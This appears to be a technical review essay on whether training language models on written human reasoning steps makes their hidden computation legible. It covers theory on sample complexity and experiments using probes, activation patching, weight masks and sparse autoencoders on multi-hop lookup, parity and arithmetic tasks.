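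In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", with only the answer as a target and no written steps. On their larger dataset, questions with three lookups needed ten times as many training examples as questions with two, and questions with four needed a hundred times as many as questions with two. The number of layers required grows in proportion to the number of lookups. Where training succeeded, the models represented the intermediate people layer by layer, so training on answers alone can also produce internal steps.

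Limited depth pushes a model that can write toward putting its steps in the text. A model that must answer immediately has to fit every step into one forward pass, so on tasks of moderate length it may have more human-like steps inside a single pass than the model that writes.

### Fewer examples for each small step

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) made an early mathematical case for decomposition. Its main example is parity. Given a string of $d$ bits, half of which matter, the network has to learn whether the number of ones among the relevant bits is odd or even, without being told which bits those are. With 32 bits, there are about 600 million possible sets of 16. A nearly correct set doesn't help, because leaving out one relevant bit makes the result no better than chance.

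The decomposition pairs up the relevant bits, gives the parity of each pair, then the parity of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the answer. If the relevant bits in a smaller example are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the labels are "odd", "even" and finally "odd". Each label depends on only two earlier values, and 32 bits form only 496 pairs. Wies and colleagues trained on the average loss over all these labels and proved that a simple recurrent network (an older design that reads its input one token at a time) then learns the task with a number of updates that grows polynomially in $d$. Without the labels, gradient descent needs exponentially many updates.

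The proof also accounts for mistakes, because the network reads correct steps in training but reads its own steps, which may be wrong, when it is used. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. For 32 bits there are 15 labels, so a 0.1% error rate on each gives at most 1.5% wrong answers. Wies and colleagues extended the result to every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time by using each operation of a logic circuit as a step. In their experiment, a BERT-sized transformer easily learned 32-bit parity with the labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

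For parity, this is fairly strong evidence about the whole system. If a network cannot feasibly learn to get the answer from the question alone, a network that has learned the task with steps almost certainly gets the answer from the written labels. This reasoning doesn't apply to the arithmetic task, where one-digit numbers allow only 1,000 questions and a network could memorise them all. The theorem also provides no information about hidden states. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theorem's proof relies on a regime where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model around its random starting weights. The network can succeed there without learning any meaningful internal features.

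Wen and colleagues proved something closer to legibility for parity in a simplified one-layer transformer, using steps that add one relevant bit at a time. After training, attention at each step falls almost entirely on the bit that the step needs, so a person can read the hidden set of bits from the attention pattern. The proof requires one layer, a particular starting point, and steps that each need only one new bit. Multi-layer transformers also learned a small parity task without steps, but took up to 1,000 passes over the data, while five were enough with steps. Their attention also became sparse (concentrated on few tokens), so sparse attention is not specific to training on written steps. On the GSM8K word problems, a version of the Qwen2 model trained further on mathematics had sparser attention than the general version. That training included worked solutions but also much else,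 so the comparison is weak evidence that the steps had an effect.

### Later theory on the number of examples

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) set up a general framework in which a single unknown rule maps the text so far to the next token and runs $T$ times before the answer appears. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that if the set of possible rules has finite complexity, a learner that sees every step needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on $T$. For a learner that sees only answers, the number can range from constant to proportional to $T$, depending on the set of rules. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the best possible rate for two-token alphabets with a simple method in which several predictors trained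 on resampled data vote on each token.

The saving in examples depends on using the same rule at every step. If each step may have its own rule, the number of examples has to grow with the number of steps. The "rule" in this theory is the network's entire mapping from text to next token, so using one rule doesn't require the network to reuse any internal part. A network with a hundred separate adders counts as one rule, and so does a committee of voting networks.

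How much the steps help also depends on which mistakes they expose. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, compare the correct rule $h_\star$ with every rival $h$ that gives wrong answers on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of questions, and define

$$I(\varepsilon) = \inf_{h}\; -\log \Pr\big[h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ agree on both steps and answer}\big]$$

The number of examples needed is then proportional to $1/I(\varepsilon)$ instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon$. If every rival that gets 1% of answers wrong also writes different steps half the time, $I$ is 0.69 and the learner needs about 69 times fewer examples. But if one rival writes perfect steps and gets its answer by a separate route that is wrong 1% of the time, it agrees with the correct rule on 99% of questions. $I$ then falls to 0.01, and step labels no longer reduce the number of examples needed. Step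 labels are therefore least useful for ruling out networks that write correct steps but bypass them to get the answer, which are the networks that matter most here.

### Weight decay

Most training also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Unlike the losses above, this penalty can differ between two networks with identical outputs. Braun and colleagues found that in the smallest-weight solutions of their linear network, the training data determine how similar the hidden states are to one another, leaving only rotations and reflections free. Pan and colleagues describe research on multi-step questions in which networks first memorise answers and later switch to a more general computation, partly because of weight decay.

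Weight decay favours computation that needs only small weights, whether or not it follows human steps. Computing $(a+b)c$ by adding first takes one multiplication, while computing $ac + bc$ takes two, so the human order may need smaller weights in the arithmetic task. When the intermediate results are in the text, reading them may need even smaller weights.

### The generalisation bound for step-trained models

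Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, offer a theory of why step-trained models cope better with new combinations. Their models learn single facts and then questions that chain two of them. Some test questions use pairs of relations seen together in training, and a share $\alpha$ use unfamiliar pairs. If training has fully covered the familiar kind, the bound for a step-trained model is

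$$\text{error}^2 \le \frac{2R^2\alpha}{N}\Big[D\big(P_{\text{new}}(C|X)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(C|X)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\, D\big(P_{\text{new}}(Y|X,C)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(Y|X,C)\big)\Big]$$

Here "error" is the gap between performance on training questions and on new ones, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $R$ limits how widely the loss varies. $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The first divergence is for the step from the question to the intermediate result, and the second is for the step from there to the answer. The bound is small if both steps resemble the training data, even when their combination is new.

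The two parts add up to the divergence for steps and answers together, which is never smaller than the divergence for answers alone, so splitting the divergence doesn't by itself tighten the bound. The argument for a benefit is that step training covers each part separately and so keeps both divergences small. Experiments support the prediction about behaviour: models trained with steps learned to answer questions with unfamiliar pairs, while models trained without them still failed after millions of updates. Wrong steps in the training data raise the bound, though errors in the second step alone did little harm when they affected fewer than a fifth of the examples.

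The right-hand side contains only $R$, $N$, $\alpha$ and distributions of text, with no weights or hidden states. The bound therefore applies equally to a network that finds the intermediate fact and uses it and to one that produces the same text another way. Yao, Ren and colleagues connect the two terms to two stages of a circuit in their models, but the evidence for that circuit comes from examining the models' internals, not from the bound.

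### What each kind of training leaves free

Training a model to imitate human steps constrains its text most tightly, because the model has to reproduce the chosen decomposition and even its wording. But the hidden computation can still vary, and the answer may not depend on the text.

Under step-level rewards, a model can write any steps that the grader approves. It could write "2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 4 = 12" instead of adding 2 and 3 first and still get full marks, so a researcher can't know from the training method which decomposition to look for. These rewards may also add less information than they seem to. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that, if the data cover enough of the possible solutions, grading every step has no inherent statistical advantage over grading the whole solution. This is compatible with the results of Hanneke and colleagues, because their answer-only learner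 never sees any steps, while the learner here sees complete solutions and lacks only the separate grades.

Outcome rewards on steps that the model writes itself leave even the text free. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

$$\sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

which is the total probability of reaching the right answer by way of any text. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed how loose this reward is on their chain task. A model that wanders back and forth for arbitrarily long can score almost as well as one that walks straight to the end. Even so, they proved that training leads a one-layer transformer to the direct walk, provided that enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain. Without such easy examples, learning becomes infeasible as chains get longer. The reward permits both methods, and it is the course of training that selects one.

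### Predictions for the five tests

A probe should easily decode the sum just before a step-trained model writes "5". It is less certain to succeed when the model must answer immediately. The worked text begins by copying "2 + 3 =", so the loss requires the sum only at the equals sign, and a probe may not find it at the question's tokens.

If a researcher swaps the hidden sum at the equals sign, the model should write the new number, and its answer should change to match if it reads its own text. The loss gives no reason to expect a swap to work when the model goes from question to answer in a single pass. If the network trained only on answers does better on this single-pass test, that would fit the argument from depth.

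The losses neither reward nor penalise using separate weights for addition and multiplication. Weight decay may favour sharing some weights, so removing the adder could easily damage the multiplier too. Reuse looks more promising, because weight decay should favour one adder over several when the model writes its steps and one is enough. Duplicate adders, a form of the fracture that Kumar and colleagues found, would count against this.

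Networks should often bypass the written steps on small tasks, where they can learn the answer directly from the question and nothing penalises them for it. Bypassing should become rarer as tasks grow beyond what a single pass can compute or answer-only training can teach. On 32-bit parity, a model trained on steps should do no better than chance without its written labels.

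## Looking for the human steps inside the network

The most direct published comparison of networks trained with and without written steps is by Yao and colleagues. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) had trained models on answers alone in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. Yao and colleagues used the same task and architecture but added the intermediate step to the training data, so the earlier models serve as a baseline.

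### Two lookups without written steps

The task is to chain two facts. A model that knows "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964". The intermediate result is Michelle. These names are only an illustration. Wang and colleagues generated random facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations to other entities, for a total of 40,000 single facts. Every entity and relation is one token, so a two-step question has three tokens: "Barack", "wife" and "born in".

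The model saw all the single facts in training. It also saw many two-step questions with their answers, but these used only 95% of the facts. Some test questions were built from that 95% but had not appeared in training (familiar combinations). Others chained facts from the remaining 5%, which the model had seen only on their own (new combinations).

The model had eight layers and the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2. It fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, but its accuracy on the familiar test questions had never exceeded 9.2% by then. When training continued for about 50 times as long, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a kind of late generalisation that researchers call "grokking". Accuracy on new combinations was still zero after two million updates.

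Wang and colleagues examined the trained model with the logit lens and activation patching. By layer 5, the model has looked up Barack's wife, and "Michelle" is readable at the position of "wife". The state at the position of "born in" still holds the "born in" relation. The layers above combine the two and retrieve her birth year, 1964. So the model does the lookups in the order a person would, within a single forward pass, although nobody showed it any steps.

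The same experiment shows that decoding an intermediate answer doesn't prove the model uses it. "Michelle" was already readable at layer 5 when grokking began, but changing the state then had very little effect on the answer, and the model was probably recalling memorised questions. "Michelle" was also readable for new combinations, which the model always got wrong. Attention doesn't cover later tokens, so the hidden states at "wife" are the same whether or not "born in" follows. The model had also learned the single fact "Barack, wife, Michelle", which requires it to produce "Michelle" at that position. Training on single facts was therefore enough to put the name there, even if nothing later used it.

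The second lookup fails on new combinations. Each layer has its own weights, so upper layers cannot use a fact stored only in lower ones. The model needs another copy of a fact higher up to use it in the second lookup, but training does not reward storing that copy if the fact never came second. Two further results support this explanation. A variant that shares weights between layers did better on new combinations. The ordinary model also handled new combinations without written steps when the task was to compare two people's ages. It can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough.

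*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports a looser connection between grokking and internal structure. Among transformers that share weights between layers, those that had not grokked followed the same path on familiar data as those that had. A model could also grok without acquiring the general circuit. A late jump in test accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign that a network has started to work in steps.

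### The same task with the intermediate step

Yao and colleagues used the same numbers of entities, relations and layers, but trained the model to answer each two-step question with "Michelle, 1964" instead of "1964". This model got nearly all familiar combinations right within about 4,000 updates, and learned to handle new ones too. Even a two-layer version got 99.4% of new combinations right after 20,000 updates.

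| Training and test question | Where the intermediate entity is readable | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, familiar combination | Layer 5, at "wife" | Right, after very long training |
| Answers only, new combination | Layer 5, at "wife" | Wrong |
| With steps, familiar combination | Layer 3, at "born in" | Right |
| With steps, new combination | Layer 5, at "born in" | Right |

The step-trained model works in two stages. In the pass that writes "Michelle", the lower layers look up Barack's wife, and her name becomes readable at "born in", the last token of the question. The remaining layers only carry the name to the output. The next pass has "Michelle" in its input and looks up her year of birth. In this pass, changing the states at "Barack" and "wife" did not affect the answer, so Yao and colleagues left them out of the circuit.

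That is good evidence that the whole system is legible on this task. The loss would have allowed the model to work out the answer again from "Barack" and "wife", but it seems to take the intermediate result from its own text. (Larger models often have bypasses, which need tests of their own.)

Yao and colleagues also consider the difference between layers 3 and 5 important, suggesting that finding the intermediate entity earlier leaves more layers for the second lookup. But the two readings come from different positions, "wife" in one model and "born in" in the other. Both models also learned the single facts, so the step-trained model must be able to produce "Michelle" at "wife" too. A fair comparison would read both models at both positions. More importantly, the step-trained model does its second lookup in the next pass, where all eight layers are available again, so finishing the first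 lookup at layer 3 doesn't help it.

Finishing the first lookup early does help a model that has to make both lookups in one pass. Pan and colleagues describe work in which pretrained models got many two-step questions wrong because they finished the first lookup too late. Feeding later hidden states back into earlier layers could correct these errors.

The patching in both studies is weaker than an interchange test. The researchers replaced one token of the question, for example "wife" with "brother", and copied the resulting hidden state into the original run. They checked whether the model's top answer changed, but not whether it changed to the answer the human steps predict. The answer could change even if the hidden state held only the relation, "wife" or "brother", and not the person it refers to. A stricter test would copy the state from a question about Malia's mother, who is also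 Michelle. If later layers use only the intermediate entity, the answer should still be 1964.

### Whether the steps are internalised

Yao and colleagues conclude that training on written steps "internalizes" the reasoning, because the circuit has as many stages as written steps. A model they trained on three-step questions had three stages. But each stage is a separate forward pass, and the written name connects them. Any model that writes one token per step will make one pass per step, so the matching count is weak evidence about how the network is organised. These results are consistent with offloading to the text.

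The model's behaviour on longer questions also fits offloading. A model trained on one-step and two-step questions could not answer three-step questions, but it succeeded when the researchers split each one into two overlapping two-step questions and tested them separately. Once they included three-step questions in training, accuracy rose above 90% on both familiar and new combinations. The model seems to have learned to write chains of the lengths it had seen, rather than to repeat a single lookup as often as necessary.

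Offloading would also explain the success on new combinations. After the model writes "Michelle", the second lookup starts again from the first layer, so it can use the copy of the fact that the model learned from the single facts and no longer needs another copy in the upper layers. The better generalisation probably comes from this extra pass, so we can't infer that a single pass has become more orderly.

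Yao and colleagues ran one check without the written name. They gave a step-trained model "Barack, wife, born in" followed by a mask token, a placeholder with no information about Michelle. To imitate two passes, they doubled the number of layers by reusing the same weights. The model could still produce the right final answer at the mask's position.

Since the name was not in the text, the information for the second lookup must have come from hidden states. The model can therefore do the task without writing the intermediate result if it gets a second run through its layers. The main benefit of that second run is that it makes the facts in the lower layers available again, so the check does not show that the original eight layers can make both lookups in a single run. It is also unclear how much of the result comes from training on steps, since Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights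 between layers helps with new combinations even when training contains no steps. Running the same check on a model trained only on answers would help settle this.

Pan and colleagues cite a similar finding from another experiment that replaced the written steps with placeholders. The logit lens could still recover the missing steps from the model's deeper layers. Some developers now deliberately train models to reason internally instead of writing out the steps, which is called latent reasoning.

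Yao and colleagues also tested how much the content of the steps matters by replacing some with random entities in a two-layer model's training data. When 5% of the intermediate entities were wrong but all the final answers were right, accuracy on new combinations fell from 99.4% to 51.3%. When 5% of the final answers were wrong instead, accuracy was 97.8%. Performance on this task therefore depends on correct intermediate steps, not just more tokens. With errors only in the final answers, the circuit for the first lookup remained fairly intact while the circuit for the second degraded more. This suggests the model learns the two lookups somewhat separately, though it does them in separate passes anyway.

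### Iteration heads

An earlier study had already worked out, component by component, how a small network can use its own written steps. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on tasks that update a running value. If $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the value the model should write, the rule is

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

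One of the tasks was a version of parity in which every bit matters. For each bit, the model writes 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1 it should write 1, 1, 0, 1.

To write the third value, the model needs the previous value and the third input bit. The previous value is the token at the current position. To find the input bit, the model has to compute its position from how many values it has written. Suppose the four bits are at positions 1 to 4, a marker that ends the input is at position 5, and the two values written so far are at positions 6 and 7. At position 7, the first layer's attention goes to the marker and retrieves its position. The first feedforward network can then compute 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The second layer's attention goes to position 3 and retrieves the bit there, 1. The second feedforward network combines this with the previous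 value, also 1, and the model writes 0.

Cabannes and colleagues described this mechanism in theory and then found it in trained models. They called it an iteration head. The attention patterns hardly changed with the values of the input bits, since attention is only used to find the right position. The feedforward network in the second layer applies the rule $F$. To confirm this division of roles, the researchers trained a model to copy its input and then retrained only that feedforward network on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy.

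This comes close to legibility, since a person can predict which part has to change for a new task. Still, the steps are written in the text, and each forward pass performs only one of them. The tasks are also unusually simple, because every step applies the same rule to one new input. Two-layer models learned one of the harder tasks much better when trained with steps than without. But the iteration heads come from the models trained with steps, so they show how a network can use written steps, not how it would have computed the answer without them.

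### Ordered subtasks in ordinary language models

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so most studies of pretrained models either change the prompt or examine a model as it is. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave the models 15 tasks with two subtasks each, such as finding the opposite of a word and capitalising it. The prompt contained five examples like "fast → Slow", followed by a new word. They did not train the models on decompositions or include intermediate results in the prompt.

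In one experiment, the researchers blocked attention to the five examples from a chosen layer upward. When the block began in the earliest layers, the model could not work out the task. When it began somewhat later, the model tended to give an intermediate answer, such as "slow" without the capital. When it began later still, the model gave "Slow". The models therefore seem to pick up one subtask's rule in earlier layers than the other's.

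Yang and colleagues then tested whether a hidden state from the combined task could make the model do one subtask alone. They averaged the state at the last token over 100 prompts for the combined task and copied it into prompts that contained no examples. A score of 0 meant no improvement, and 1 meant the accuracy that the model reaches with five examples of the subtask. The average score for six tasks in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.66, but in each task one subtask scored at least 0.88 and the other scored below 0.5. For "fast → Slow", finding the opposite scored 0.92 and capitalising scored 0.24. So in these tasks, the state contained a usable instruction for one subtask but only part of what the model needs for the other.

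Those two experiments looked at the rules for the subtasks, while Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the intermediate results. When the task was to name a country's capital in lower case, the ordinary name of the capital ranked highest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. The capital's name can therefore be decoded from the middle layers, but to know whether the later layers use it, the researchers would have to swap in another capital and see whether the answer changes. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because Pan and colleagues describe Llama 2 models that reliably recalled an intermediate entity but often failed to apply it in the next lookup.

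Even so, if ordinary models already handle subtasks in order, finding the same order in a step-trained model does not show that the written steps caused it. This comparison has a weakness, because the training data of pretrained models probably includes many worked solutions written by people. The small models that Wang and colleagues trained on answers alone don't have this problem, and they also made their lookups in order.

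### Less internal activity when the steps are supplied

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, looked for signs that written steps take over work that a model would otherwise do internally. They measured how much hidden states change as a model writes. Their score is the average, over every token $i$ of the response after the first, of

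$$\sum_{l} w_i^{l}\,\lVert h_i^{l} - h_{i-1}^{l}\rVert$$

where the last factor is the distance between the hidden states at layer $l$ for two neighbouring tokens. The weight $w_i^{l}$ is largest for the layers that change the current token's state the most. A high score means that the hidden states change a lot from token to token in the layers that are doing the most.

In models trained for reasoning, correct answers to maths problems usually had higher scores than wrong ones, but the score isn't much better than simpler measures. For Qwen3-1.7B on a 500-problem maths test, a randomly chosen correct response had a 78% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ranking responses from shortest to longest did equally well. The score still helped distinguish correct from wrong responses when they were of similar length.

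The first relevant experiment changed only the prompt. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B maths problems with none, half or all of a solution written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and in a further condition added the answer. As they supplied more, Qwen3-4B answered more accurately and wrote less. The average score fell with half the solution but returned almost to its original level with all of it.

That apparent recovery came from a change in the mix of correct and wrong responses. Suppose correct responses score 10, wrong ones score 6, and half are correct, so the average is 8. If the scores fall to 9 and 5 while the share of correct responses rises to 75%, the average is still 8. In the experiment, too, the scores of both correct and wrong responses fell as the researchers supplied more of the solution. Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the supplied steps substituted for internal computation.

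They also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly while the score fell steadily. Responses also became shorter, but more gradually, so their length probably does not explain the whole decline in the score. This decline goes against the hope that training on written solutions makes a model carry out more of the steps internally. But the model had trained on the test problems, so it may have memorised their solutions, which is also how Furuya and Tanimura interpret the result. A test on new problems would be more informative.

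Other training had the opposite effect. The version of Qwen3-4B that its developers had tuned for reasoning scored higher than the base model, even with its "thinking" mode off, and turning that mode on raised the score further. Training for reasoning in general may therefore increase internal activity, while training on the solutions to particular problems reduces it.

All these results measure how much the hidden states change, not the structure of the change. A network could score low while following the human steps exactly, or score high while computing something quite different. The score also depends on the overall size of the hidden states, which fine-tuning can alter. I think the fine-tuning result is weak evidence for offloading.

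### Sparser features under step-by-step prompts

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, asked whether step-by-step prompts make hidden states easier to interpret. They used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and did not change the models' weights. They gave the models word problems from GSM8K, either alone or after three examples with worked solutions.

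The researchers trained sparse autoencoders to analyse the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can describe. In this study, a language model wrote a description of each feature, then used that description to predict when the feature would be active. The interpretability score is the correlation between those predictions and the feature's actual activity, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one 0.

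In the larger model, the average score was 0.056 with worked examples and −0.013 without them. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are close to zero, so the descriptions were nearly useless in either case. In the smaller model, the scores were almost the same, at 0.018 and 0.016. Worked examples also left more of the hidden state close to zero in both models, especially the larger one.

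Chen and colleagues then copied features from runs with worked examples into runs without them. This made the correct answer more probable in the larger model but had no reliable benefit in the smaller one. In the 2025 version of the paper, they called this a "clear scale threshold". In the version published in 2026, they describe it more cautiously as a contrast between two scales, which is all that two models can establish.

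The patching gives little support to the idea that the steps occupy separate, identifiable parts of the network. In the larger model, copying randomly chosen features often helped more than copying the features that differed most between the two formats. The researchers conclude that the useful information is spread across many features. That makes it harder to tell which step any one feature represents.

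The design also can't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of having examples. Three examples with bare answers would have been a better comparison, because they would also show the type of problem. All the measurements come from layer 2, at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any steps. The larger model has 32 layers, so most of its computation happens after layer 2. The study therefore shows that the prompt affects early hidden states, but it doesn't test training on human decompositions.

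### Types of reasoning step in hidden states

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, studied newer and larger models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B) as they wrote out their reasoning. The study did not vary training or prompt style. The researchers divided the models' written solutions into passages and had GPT-5 label each one as one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts, or doing arithmetic. These categories come from the stages of problem solving in George Pólya's 1945 book *How to Solve It*. In a sample of 84 passages, GPT-5's label matched the human annotators' majority label 76% of the time.

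Linear probes could identify the operations from hidden states, and they did best in the middle layers. A probe may just be detecting words, since a passage of arithmetic is full of numbers, so Jeong and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text alone. The words accounted for much of the result but not all of it. For Qwen3-8B, the probe on hidden states scored 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.849 for a classifier using only the words and 0.718 for one using only the passage's position in the solution.

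Two further experiments support this. When the same token appeared in passages of different types, its hidden states were mixed in the early layers but separated by operation in the middle layers. When the researchers blocked attention from the first token of a passage to the 30 tokens before it, the sign of the coming operation weakened. The model therefore uses what it has already written to form this part of its hidden state. This second experiment measured only the hidden state, so it is still unclear whether the model needs that information to carry out the operation.

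The labels also describe only the kind of step the text expresses, not the value the step should produce. When Jeong and colleagues applied their probes to solutions with wrong final answers, the probes identified operations almost as well in passages with factual errors (0.955) as in passages without them (0.971). A hidden state can therefore indicate that the model is doing arithmetic even when the arithmetic is wrong. To find out whether a network has computed that 17 + 26 is 43, a researcher still has to look for a representation of 43 inside it and test what happens when that representation changes.

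## Testing whether subtasks have separate and reusable parts

Two of the five tests involve a network's weights. One tests whether a researcher can remove the adder without breaking the multiplier, and the other tests whether the network uses the same adder wherever it has to add.

The main experiments on these questions used networks trained only on answers, or existing language models. None of them varied training on human decompositions, so they can't show whether such training helps. They do show how much separateness and reuse networks develop anyway, and a model trained on steps would need to have more of both before we could credit the steps.

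### Finding a subtask's weights with a mask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, introduced a way to find the weights that a subtask needs. For the adder in (a + b) · c, it would work like this:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights so that it cannot learn anything more.
2. Give every weight an on/off switch, which starts with a 90% chance of being on.
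3. Run the network on plain sums, setting the switches at random according to their probabilities. Raise the probability of switches that help with the sums, and apply a penalty that pushes all the probabilities down.
4. When the probabilities settle, keep the weights whose switches are more likely on than off, and set the rest to zero.

The pattern of switches is called a mask, and the weights it keeps form the subnetwork for addition. If $w_i$ is a weight, $b_i$ is its switch (1 or 0), and $l_i$ is the number that sets the switch's probability, then mask training minimises

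$$L_{\text{sums}}(b_1 w_1, \dots, b_N w_N) + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

by changing only the $l_i$. A larger $\alpha$ removes more weights. The switches have to be fully on or off, because a dial could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

The researcher first runs the subnetwork alone, which should add correctly but fail to multiply. The researcher then inverts the mask, removing the adder's weights and restoring all the others. If the parts are separate, this network should multiply correctly but fail to add. The inverted mask is the stricter test, because passing it shows that multiplication does not need the adder's weights. However, it can miss a real separation if both operations use the same output layer. Removing the adder then damages that layer too, so multiplication fails even though the computations before that layer are separate.

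Csordás and colleagues masked weights instead of whole neurons because two functions can use the same neuron but reach it through different weights.

### Different functions, and the same function twice

Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to either add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified the operation. This should encourage the operations to share weights. They did share many in the first and last layers, but fewer in between, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

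The researchers gave multiplication problems to the addition subnetwork of each model. In a simple feedforward network, the subnetwork tended to add the numbers despite the instruction to multiply, as a separate adder would. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, it tended to produce invalid outputs, which suggests that addition and multiplication were more intertwined there.

The second experiment tested reuse. The networks had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. One adder would be enough if the network could send both pairs through it. The feedforward network received the pairs in two passes because it could not use one adder for both at once. The researchers then found the weights for each pair and removed them.

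| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for a + b | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for c + d | 99% | 3% |

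The networks had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because sending data to a shared part is hard to learn. The same weights have to move and transform the numbers, so both pairs of numbers would need to reach a shared adder in the same form, and learning a second adder may be easier.

This result applies only partly to transformers. A transformer layer uses the same weights at every position, so one adder could add two pairs of numbers in different parts of the text. The result is more relevant when one addition has to follow another, because a transformer then needs two adders unless it writes its steps. Csordás and colleagues did not train any networks on written steps, so their result leaves open whether a model that writes its steps would use one adder for both additions.

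They also tested a transformer and an LSTM on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained both networks on the full range of commands and froze the weights. In one test, they then trained a mask on a restricted set where "jump" appeared only by itself, but other verbs appeared in combinations such as "walk twice". A network with one part for "jump" and another for "twice" would need both parts for the restricted set, so the mask should keep them.

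The remaining subnetworks did much worse on combinations with "jump". In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the JUMP action. The networks therefore handled "jump twice" partly with weights they didn't need for either "jump" or "walk twice". Masks trained on easy school maths problems also did worse on harder problems of the same type.

This is good evidence against a clean division into words and rules, but the problem may be smaller than it suggests. The penalty removes every weight that the restricted commands don't need, including any that only make a general rule more reliable. Lepori and colleagues also object that nobody looked for the part that performs "twice". A network could have such a part and also have extra weights for particular combinations.

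### Separable subtasks in pictures and sentences

Lepori and colleagues looked for separate, reusable parts in networks trained on combined rules, such as a rule that one shape must be inside another and touch it. The network sees four images and has to choose the only one that breaks the rule.

To test "inside" by itself, the researchers used examples where the odd image had touching shapes but neither was inside the other. To test "touching", they used an odd image where one shape was inside the other without touching it. They expected that removing the subnetwork for "inside" would cause more errors on the first kind of example than on the second. They ran similar tests on the number of shapes in a picture, and on grammar rules that combine a singular subject with a singular verb. They used standard image classifiers for the pictures and a four-layer version of BERT for the sentences.

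Lepori and colleagues found the expected pattern in many networks, though few divided the task perfectly. In one picture task, "touching" had a small, separate subnetwork, while the weights for the number of shapes were spread more widely. Removing the "touching" subnetwork therefore had a selective effect, but there was little evidence that the network handled number separately.

Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so a mask may isolate a subnetwork that the original network never used. To check for this, the researchers repeated the search in networks with random weights. Three of the results from trained networks did not differ significantly from those from random networks, so those three provide no evidence that training produced separate parts. The other results differed significantly.

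*Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) gives a similar reason for caution. The researchers selected neurons in the language model Mistral 7B that were especially active on one type of text, and removed enough of them to lower the model's accuracy on that text by about 20%. Removing the neurons for biology mostly hurt biology and related subjects. But removing those for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its original level, a greater loss than removing the neurons selected for the proceedings. The pattern of overlap between topics was partly similar even in a model with random weights. The study tested topics rather than subtasks, but tests of subtasks also need a comparison with a random-weight model.

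Lepori and colleagues trained their networks only on the combined rule, with no separate labels for "inside" and "touching", so separate parts can develop from training on answers alone.

BERT networks pretrained on ordinary text developed separate parts more reliably than networks trained from scratch, but pretraining did not have this effect in the image networks. So earlier training can affect how separate the parts are, at least for language, but this pretraining did not use tasks broken into human steps. The experiments also did not test whether a detector for "inside" would work in a different task.

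### Shared components in language models

Training a mask over every weight of a large language model takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually look for a circuit among larger components, such as attention heads and feedforward blocks. They estimate how much each component affects the model's answer and keep the ones that affect it most.

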